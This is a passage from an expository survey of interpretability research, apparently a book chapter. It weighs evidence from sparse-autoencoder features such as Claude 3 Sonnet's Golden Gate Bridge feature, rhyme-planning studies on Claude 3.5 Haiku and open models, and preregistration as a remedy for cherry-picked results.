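The second term penalizes strength, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild them with a strength of 5, so the penalty is smaller. If such activations are common, the autoencoder will tend to learn that direction as a feature. This is what researchers want if the direction stands for one concept. But if two concepts often occur together, the autoencoder may merge them into one feature, because the loss favors lower total strength and does not measure meaning.

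Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that did.

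### Turning up the bridge

Nearly all of the bridge feature's strongest activations come from mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations also come from mentions of other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The feature responds to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to photographs of the bridge, even though the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

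To find out what the feature does, the team fixed its strength at ten times the highest value seen in the training data and let the model continue from there. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model originally answered "Walk", but with the feature raised it recommended walking across the bridge.

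This experiment is better evidence than a list of matching passages. Templeton and colleagues labelled the features from the text that activates them, then changed them on prompts where they were inactive, so the labelling did not guarantee that the output would change to match. But the team usually had to push features beyond their normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features normally act together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Saphra's warning about putting networks into states that never occur in training applies here. The experiment is stronger evidence of what the direction can do at an extreme strength than of what it does when someone mentions the bridge in passing.

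The team tested a less famous feature more thoroughly. It activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python code. It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It responded to division by zero too, so it wasn't limited to typos. When the team turned it up, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error. Each of these checks could have refuted the label "errors in code", so the label is much more than a just-so story. The team adds that there are probably many other features for other kinds of error.

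### How Anthropic guarded against selection

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They began with features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. They called these features "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", because a simple program can recognise such text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active and 98% of those on which it was more strongly active.

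To test how interpretable the typical feature was, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, did a blinded rating of 412 sets of examples from 162 features and neurons. The examples came from 11 levels of activation, not just the top. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented. Readers can also check for themselves on a public website that shows every feature and can sort them at random.

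As a further check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. For another check, they trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a close match for each of the four showcase features, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92.

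For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. They wrote and scored labels much as OpenAI had with GPT-4, but used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus. Opus also rated how well the activating text fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The features scored higher than the neurons on both tests. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons, since for 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

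These are unusually good precautions, but they protect only some of the paper's evidence:

| Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet | How the team chose the cases |
|---|---|
| Features are easier to label than neurons | At random |
| Detailed tests of four features, including the bridge | For their straightforward meanings |
| Turning features up or down changes the output | Features of interest, with no overall success rate |
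| Features steer better than simpler directions | Seven cases where steering with features had worked |
| Features reveal the steps of a piece of reasoning | A "somewhat cherry-picked" prompt |

The comparison with simpler directions is the weakest item. For each of the seven features, the team built a simpler direction by subtracting the model's activations on one or two contrasting examples from those on matching ones. Most of these directions failed to steer the model as expected. But every feature in the comparison was included because it had already succeeded, which strongly favored the features. In a fair test, the team would have chosen the concepts first and then tried both methods on all of them. The team describes the comparison as qualitative and doesn't claim that it shows a practical advantage.

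In the reasoning example, the model must name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that contributed most to the answer "Sacramento" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effect, so a feature's activation is a poor guide to its importance. On some other prompts, the same analysis found only features for the input or output words, which the team attributes to having studied a single layer.

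The random samples have limits too. The median neuron scores 0, so neurons are an easy standard to beat, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The automated tests also rely on language models as judges, which have the weaknesses already described for neuron labels. And the ratings from 0 to 3 cover only text on which the feature is active, so they measure how well that text fits the label, but not how reliably the feature activates on text that fits. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure the latter and checked it only informally, for instance with the Wikipedia openings.

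A sample of the features found also gives no information about the ones that weren't found. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They think the complete set of features may be orders of magnitude larger than the set they found.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with ready-made autoencoders for each of its 32 layers.

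They reproduced the basic result. In layer 18 they found a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and turning the feature up changed this to coffee. They also found features for grief, hypothetical statements and lists that worked similarly well.

Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", and therefore also to "coffin". When the team turned down this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone.

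The coffin example counts against the label more than against the feature. Someone who had labelled it "words beginning with coff" could have predicted both what activated it and what happened at the funeral. People usually find features by searching the labels, so someone who wanted to stop a model discussing coffee might pick this feature and also stop it discussing coffins.

Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features with "coffee" in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases that fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance.

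Some of their evidence about steering is weaker. When they amplified a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is", the answer changed from baseball to soccer at a low setting and to tennis at a higher one. They present the change to soccer as unexpected behaviour. But they show only one short completion for each setting, and any small disturbance might switch a model from one popular sport to another. Repeating each setting with many random seeds would show whether the feature favours soccer.

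Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their examples too. They lacked the resources to be "exhaustive or even properly representative", and offer their cases as a caution against generalising from successes. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have faults that are so easy to find. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on a feature as a safeguard, but we can't infer from it what share of labels are wrong. The dictionaries also differed greatly in size, with about 33,000 features per layer in Llama and up to 34 million in Claude, and a different model wrote the labels. Bricken and colleagues had already said that not all their features were cleanly interpretable, so the coffin feature is consistent with their account, though it contradicts the impression a reader might get from the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

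### Features without training, and features that don't return

An autoencoder can also produce sensible-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the features' automated interpretability scores were similar to those of features from trained models.

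A random network still receives real text, and each occurrence of "file" enters it as the same list of numbers. An autoencoder can pick out that list, and a language model can then label the feature correctly. Bricken and colleagues had seen many such single-token features in their shuffled transformer, but judged the trained transformer's features much richer. The two results are compatible if people notice a difference that the automated scores don't capture. The random-network paper's earlier title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new one emphasizes the scores.

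The finding weakens the claim that features are meaningful because they get good scores. It is much weaker evidence against the bridge feature. A random network can't produce fluent sentences at all, so turning up a direction in one would not produce fluent sentences about a bridge. Bricken and colleagues make the related point that the autoencoder gets no information about how the rest of the model uses the activations, so if a feature's effects match its label, the match must come from the model.

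Another worry is that a second run of the same procedure might have produced different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only around 30% were shared across seeds. Autoencoders of the type Anthropic used, which penalize the total strength of feature activations, were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than as a list of the features the model really has.

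The number of features found also depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one each for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks. "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore shorthand for saying that one way of dividing up the activations includes a direction that responds to the bridge and can make the model talk about it. Another run might divide the same information differently.

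Bricken and colleagues found matching features in two transformers, but their examples were Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64, which are distinctive kinds of text, so the matches don't settle whether features in general return with each seed. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept is more likely to get its own feature if it is common in the training text. Unusual features make the most memorable examples and may be the least likely to return, so it would be useful to know whether the features that do return are mostly those for common concepts.

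### Predictions by a critic

Most complaints about selected examples come after publication, but Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next autoencoder paper shortly before it appeared and gave each a probability. Casper thought the paper would probably include examples of features that look meaningful, edits to the model's behaviour using such features, and a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. Casper gave low odds to the other seven results, which were more demanding, such as beating a standard method of fine-tuning or finding and fixing a fault that the autoencoder's training data did not contain.

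After reading the paper, Casper scored it by a simple rule, where p is the probability of each prediction:

points = 1 − p if the paper did it, or −p if it did not

The total was −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations, but the negative total is weak evidence of that. All three likely things happened and none of the seven unlikely ones did, which was the most probable outcome under Casper's own forecasts, so the predictions were good. If the probabilities were right, the average score over many such papers would be zero, but with seven unlikely items on the list, a typical paper would score below zero and an occasional one far above it.

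Casper's choice of what to count is also open to dispute. Most of the points were for practical achievements, but Templeton and colleagues had set out to learn whether the method works on a large model at all, and they largely succeeded. They state that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. Still, Casper's list has an advantage over most criticism of the field. It specified in advance what would count as a practical success, so nobody could later accuse Casper of changing the criteria after seeing the results.

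### Steering compared with simpler methods

The bridge demonstration didn't include the most obvious comparison, asking the model to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (2025) made this kind of comparison for many concepts. Autoencoder features did worse than even simple alternatives, and no method that works on a model's internals did better than a written instruction at basic steering. These results undermine the idea, which many people took from the demonstration, that autoencoders had provided a better way to control a model. They don't undermine the original experiment as evidence about the feature, because Templeton and colleagues used steering to test whether features have the effects their labels suggest. They also said that they had not rigorously compared steering with other methods.

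In reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the labels caused much of the poor result. When its authors replaced Neuronpedia's labels with ones chosen by another method, autoencoder features performed about as well as AxBench's version of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. They conclude that autoencoders live up to the original hype "to an extent", but are no panacea. Matching LoRA is a large improvement, but written instructions still perform best.

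The reply also fits the coffin example. Neuronpedia's label for that feature referred to coffee, but turning the feature down removed a string of letters. A benchmark that selected the feature by its label would have recorded a failure to steer towards coffee, even though the feature has a consistent effect that would have been predictable from a better label.

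## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Templeton and colleagues looked for features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but a model's output depends on how features in many layers affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their best-known case, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line.

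Language models output one token at a time, so a model could write most of a line and only then choose a rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues call this improvisation and expected to find it. The alternative is planning, in which the model first chooses the last word and then writes a line that leads to it.

### How an attribution graph works

The team's main tool was a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few active features from a large dictionary, but it reads what goes into a block of neurons and imitates what comes out. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features across all layers of the model. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how putting these features in place of the neurons produces a "replacement model" that approximates the original. To study one prompt, the team then built an attribution graph:

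1. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active at each token. Where the replacement's numbers differed from the real model's, they added the difference back as an error term, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the real model's attention patterns, which specify how much each head draws on each earlier token.
2. With all this fixed, they could calculate how much each feature directly adds to each later one. If a feature has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature, for example, it adds 1.5.
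3. They dropped the weak connections, labelled the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and grouped features with similar labels.

The graph can't explain why an attention head attended where it did, because the team copied the attention patterns. It also describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Emmanuel Ameisen, the companion paper's lead author, acknowledged in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability* that researchers could easily fool themselves when labelling features by hand. The safeguard is to change the features in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects.

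Lindsey and colleagues intervene by holding activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph automatically and are uninformative. They therefore give most weight to changes in the words the model writes.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

The model processes a line break as a separate token, and the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" fed into features that were active at this line break and represented two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features fed into others that raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

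When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. According to Ameisen, suppressing both candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", produced "crabbit". The team also took a "green" feature from another poem and injected it at each token in turn while suppressing both candidates. This changed the final word only when done at the line break.

The plan also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording that led up to the rhyme. This matters because a model could store a rhyme early without using it to choose the rest of the line.

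The team injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after the team injected "green".

The planning explanation for the carrot poem is far from a just-so story, because the team had expected improvisation and several of the tests could have produced evidence against planning.

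### Does disclosure answer the cherry-picking charge?

Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about selection. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the published cases "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They also state that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

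These statements answer much of the charge, but they leave out how the other three quarters of the prompts differ from the published cases. Suppose half of a model's behaviours have tidy mechanisms and half have tangled ones, and the graphs give insight into 45% of the tidy ones and 5% of the tangled ones. The overall success rate is then 25%, but 90% of the successes are tidy. Only the overall rate comes from the paper. A reader who knew only that rate would still get a badly distorted impression of the model. The team also judged for themselves which results were "satisfying", and they say the rate is hard to quantify precisely.

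The team gives two possible explanations for finding evidence of planning in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the others, in which case the model might plan nearly every rhyme. Or the model may plan only about half of its rhymes.

Injecting "green" shows that a word placed at the line break can control the ending, even in poems where the model hadn't put one there itself. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often the model does put one there. The scoring is also a little unclear, because one of the eight lines the team prints as examples of success ends in "hare", although the injected word was "rabbit".

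The carrot poem is enough for an existence proof, but the paper's introduction also says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps. That is a claim about frequency, and a set of selected successes can't support it, however openly the team describes the selection.

### A stress test on four small models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far the finding generalises, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six publicly available transcoders. Jacopin divided the original result into three claims and tested them in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme:

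| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Position: the intervention works at only one token | Yes | Yes, in all seven combinations |
| Site: that token is the line break | Yes | No, it is the last token of the prompt or, in one case, the token before |
| Plan: features for the coming rhyme are active at the line break | In about half of the poems | No sign of them |

In the main experiments, each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word, ending for example with "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected another word, such as "around". An injection at the last token can raise the score of "around" directly, since that word could come next. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far weaker. A single sharp peak therefore shows where an intervention has the largest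 effect, and a model that improvises could produce one. An earlier paper by Jacopin had described such a peak as a replication of the Haiku result, although the peak was in a different place.

Even at the last token, the injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. In four of the other five, its probability stayed below one in 100,000.

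Jacopin cut the poems off at the last line break, intervened there, and let the models write the whole fourth line, because a model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan. With one of the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the intervention made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but it did not change the rhyme at the end. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the original poem required.

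This experiment also showed that the scoring could mislead. Jacopin had decided beforehand to count lines whose last word rhymed with the injected word, and the count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of those lines contained "around" near the start and then repeated it. When Jacopin counted only lines in which the injected word did not appear before the last word, the number instead fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this second count after seeing the results and calls it exploratory, but none of the six ways of counting showed a convincing shift towards the injected rhyme.

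All but the last of these tests depend on having found the right features. For the last, Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. The experiment replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with this patch and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the patch, the model produced its own poem's rhyme in 357 lines, so a patch that fully transferred the rhyme should have changed hundreds.

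The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. However, the patch left the last word of the third line in place, and the model could still get the rhyme from that word at later tokens. The result is therefore strong evidence that this model doesn't store a plan for the rhyme at the line break, but weaker evidence that it has no plan anywhere.

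### Why Jacopin calls it a boundary condition

Jacopin describes the result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", meaning it may show where the original finding stops applying. By Jacopin's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large as the models in the stress test, and its transcoder has roughly 10 to 2,000 times as many features as the open transcoders.

The two studies also found their features in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to what caused the rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for drawing graphs of such causes with these transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output points towards rhyming words. That search favours features that make a model say a word immediately, and it could miss features that represent a word for later use. The features Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the token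 where the intervention worked, so the experiment did not repeat the central step of the original test, removing an active plan.

The patching experiment avoids the problem of finding features, but it covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems. Jacopin leaves open whether the small models improvise or the methods failed to detect a plan. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but Jacopin withdrew the claim after reviewers objected.

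### Larger models and the last word of the line

Size alone does not seem to explain whether a model uses the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word. Patching the line break at every layer changed the rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, but in no more than 7% from any other model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, patching the line break changed the rhyme in 2% of samples, while patching the last word of the first line changed it in 75%.

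Ma and Rui also trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The classifiers worked better for larger models in all three families, even though only one model used the information. The classifier results alone would have supported a convincing just-so story about planning at the line break. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers, and five attention heads transfer most of it. The study used only five pairs of lines, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

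Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a similar result with a different method. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they subtracted its average activations on lines with the first rhyme from those on lines with the second, and added the difference at a single token. This worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 open models they tested. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Nobody has explained why a model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break while Llama with 70 billion does not.

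These results suggest that the site is a detail that varies between models, as the components of the indirect-object circuit did. Lindsey and colleagues tested each position only with features for whole words, so they didn't rule out that Claude 3.5 Haiku also takes the rhyme's sound directly from the last word. Maar and colleagues mostly steered between sounds too. When they steered a model to end on "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Planning a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", may therefore require a larger model than planning a sound.

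### Does the rest of the line follow the plan?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans if it stores a future word early (forward planning) and the stored word shapes the text before it (backward planning). Storing a rhyme early meets only the first condition. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting such features in models that had failed made "an" more likely. This is clear evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

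Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the steered models' wording led up to the new rhyme no better than their original wording did. Jacopin credits the study with reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3, which overstates its findings. The study supports the claim that planning increases with scale, but its section on couplets reports "little planning" even in the largest model.

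Maar and colleagues are more positive and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the ending. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. Lines written under steering towards a new rhyme favoured the new one about as strongly.

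The two studies may disagree because they tested the wording differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model filled in the last word, which could hide a difference between the two versions of the line. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the steered wording and nearly always after the original wording. This gap could be a sign of backward planning, but they had selected lines where the model had originally rhymed, which inflates the rate for the original wording. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

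Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" is one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two candidate rhymes, but Gemma apparently improvised it. The team counts a feature as a plan only if it points to a later word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later word. No feature met that standard, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Gemma did meet it on some programming tasks, so whether a model plans can depend on the task.

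### Checking a result on a closed model

None of these studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the transcoder, so outsiders can't reproduce the result, as Maar and colleagues point out. Anthropic has helped release tools for drawing attribution graphs on open models, and Hanna and Ameisen used such tools on Qwen3. But results from open models are only indirect evidence about Haiku, because those models may work differently. The best indirect support so far comes from Gemma 3 27B, an open model that does use the line break.

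Anyone repeating the experiment also has to guess how strongly to intervene. Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to *Circuit Tracing* for how they chose strengths. They report using six times a feature's normal activation in a test on antonyms, but Jacopin found no figure for the rhyme test, and no probability for the injected word without the intervention. By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen report multiplying the old rhyme's features by −3 and the new rhyme's by 7, and Maar and colleagues report a multiplier of 1.5.

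The missing strength value matters because the best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25, and in one combination the effect shrank steadily as the strength rose. A replication may therefore fail only because it used the wrong strength. The choice of feature matters even more. In one small model, switching to a different feature for the same rhyme group changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase left the probability below 1%, so papers also need to report the starting probability.

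Anthropic could settle some of this without releasing the model by publishing the 25 poems, every line the model wrote with and without the injected words, the injection strengths, and the rule for counting a success. Readers still couldn't rerun the experiment, but they could see which lines were counted in the 70% and whether "hare" counted as "rabbit".

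## Preregistration and held-out prediction as remedies

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, analyses and success criteria before examining the data. For example, before injecting "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues could have written down whether a line ending in "hare" would count as a success. Preregistration mainly addresses just-so stories, because it is hard to adjust an explanation after naming the result that would refute it. It also limits one kind of cherry-picking. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of favouring a false explanation, a researcher who tries them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one favourable result, compared with 5% for a researcher who commits to a single measure.

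### How to preregister a circuit study

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head copies names. With invented numbers, the study might go like this:

1. Explore freely, using prompts from ten templates and one training run of the model. Nothing found at this stage counts as a test.
2. Set aside five other templates and the checkpoints of a second training run. New names in the old templates wouldn't be enough, because the head may respond to the wording of those templates.
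3. Write down the hypothesis and at least one rival, such as that the head copies any capitalised word.
4. Fix the intervention, the measure and the pass mark. For example, replacing the head's output with its average must lower the logit difference by at least 30%, and must lower it more than the same ablation does for 95 of 100 random heads.
5. Post the plan in a public registry that records the date.
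6. Run the test once on the untouched data, report the result even if it is a failure, and label every other analysis as post hoc, meaning that the researcher chose it after seeing data.

A researcher can also test a prediction on held-out data without preregistering it, but readers then have to trust that the data were untouched. Researchers rarely lack material for such tests. If most circuit studies examine one model at one checkpoint, as Biderman and colleagues complain, the other checkpoints are still available. Interventions can be held out too. Biderman and colleagues describe researchers who noticed that language models develop grammatical structure suddenly during training. The researchers then changed when this happened, to confirm that it led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

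The best-known evidence that such commitments matter comes from psychology, where some journals publish registered reports, which are studies the journal agrees to publish after reviewing the plan and before anyone knows the outcome. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers and found that positive results were far less common in the registered reports. Preregistration may not explain all of the difference, since registered reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. An interpretability researcher who only posts a plan online gets no promise of publication and can still leave a failed study unpublished.

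### Two registered studies from 2026

Several interpretability researchers tried preregistration in 2026, including Chen, who registered tests of how well simple rules score on neuron labels. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, registered a much larger set of experiments on Mamba, a type of language model that carries forward a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary, and it responds unusually strongly to boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. In Mamba-2, each group of channels, called a head, shares one gate. Jiang and Zhang asked whether the heads whose gates respond most to the start of a text are the ones responsible for the model's processing there.

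They registered a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, components, layers, task and random seed, and ran half of it, because the plan postponed two of the four tasks. They also registered predictions about how to measure the boundary effect:

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Two existing measures have a correlation below −0.3 | Held in the two larger Mamba-2 models (about −0.44), but not in the smallest (−0.28) or in any Mamba-1 model |
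| At least three of four measures pick out similar components to the gate test, with an overlap above 0.4 | Failed, with overlaps of 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Gate values form two clusters in at least half of the cases | Held, in 87% to 100% of cases |

Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.05, so without a pass mark, Jiang and Zhang could have presented 0.15 as three times the chance level. The prediction about clusters counted a case if three of four statistical tests agreed. If the rule had required all four to agree, the largest Mamba-2 model would have failed, with only 41.8% of cases counted. Someone choosing the rule after seeing the results could therefore have made that model pass or fail.

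The study also dropped a finding. On Wikipedia text, overwriting the components that specialise in new lines raised the loss by 0.58 nats in one model and lowered it by 0.58 in another, with the other two models in between. On a more varied collection of text, the effect nearly vanished in all four. Jiang and Zhang moved this result and two others to an appendix as specific to Wikipedia. They suggest a reason for each, such as the regular paragraph breaks in Wikipedia articles, but call these hypotheses and haven't tested them.

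Jiang and Zhang added the comparison behind their paper's title while revising the paper, so it was not part of the registered plan. In the largest Mamba-2 model, they found a second set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set. Removing the second set damaged predictions near the start of a text at least as much as removing the first. They label the comparison post hoc in an appendix, but in the introduction they describe the evidence as "a pre-registered intervention grid", so a reader could easily think the main result was registered. The result appeared in two sizes of model and is probably real. They also predict the same result in other models where many channels share one gate, and others could register that prediction.

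Jordan McCann fixed four pass marks for *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which describes a two-layer transformer that checks sequences of brackets. The description had to match the network in four ways:

| What the description must match | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Mismatch below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Its weights | Error below 0.001 | 0 |
| The effects of patching its components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
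| The effects of removing its components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The three successes are empty because those tests could not have failed. McCann had planned to write the description by hand and compile it into a network, but instead built it from the trained network's own weights, so the error in the weights had to be zero. McCann also replaced the planned method of predicting the effects of interventions, which gave a correlation of −0.218 for patching in this network. The replacement equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann explains all this and calls the three passes trivial. Only the test of outputs could have failed, and it did, narrowly. McCann reported the miss and kept the original threshold, but was less careful in counting departures from the original plan. McCann calls a change in the training penalty the "one deviation", but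 also reports the new description, the new prediction method and a test sample a tenth of the planned size.

The pass marks were more useful when McCann applied the description to four other networks trained from different starting weights. Its predictions of what each component does correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led McCann to propose that such networks compute the same function but represent information in rotated coordinates. McCann tested the idea on nine copies of the language model Pythia-70M. In most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on another copy's activations than predicting their average. After a single rotation, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance.

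Neither paper links to a public registry. Jiang and Zhang mention timestamped amendments and plan versions from v0 to v6, and McCann refers to an earlier position piece, but readers can't confirm from the papers that the pass marks came before the results. The reported failures are some reassurance, because few people would invent a pass mark afterwards that their own results miss, though they are weaker evidence about the marks that the results met.

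### Finding a fact and editing it

Held-out prediction has already changed how researchers interpret one famous case study. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations and the probability it gives "Seattle".
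2. They add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls.
3. They keep the noise but restore the original activation at one token and layer. If the probability recovers, that activation carries information about the fact.

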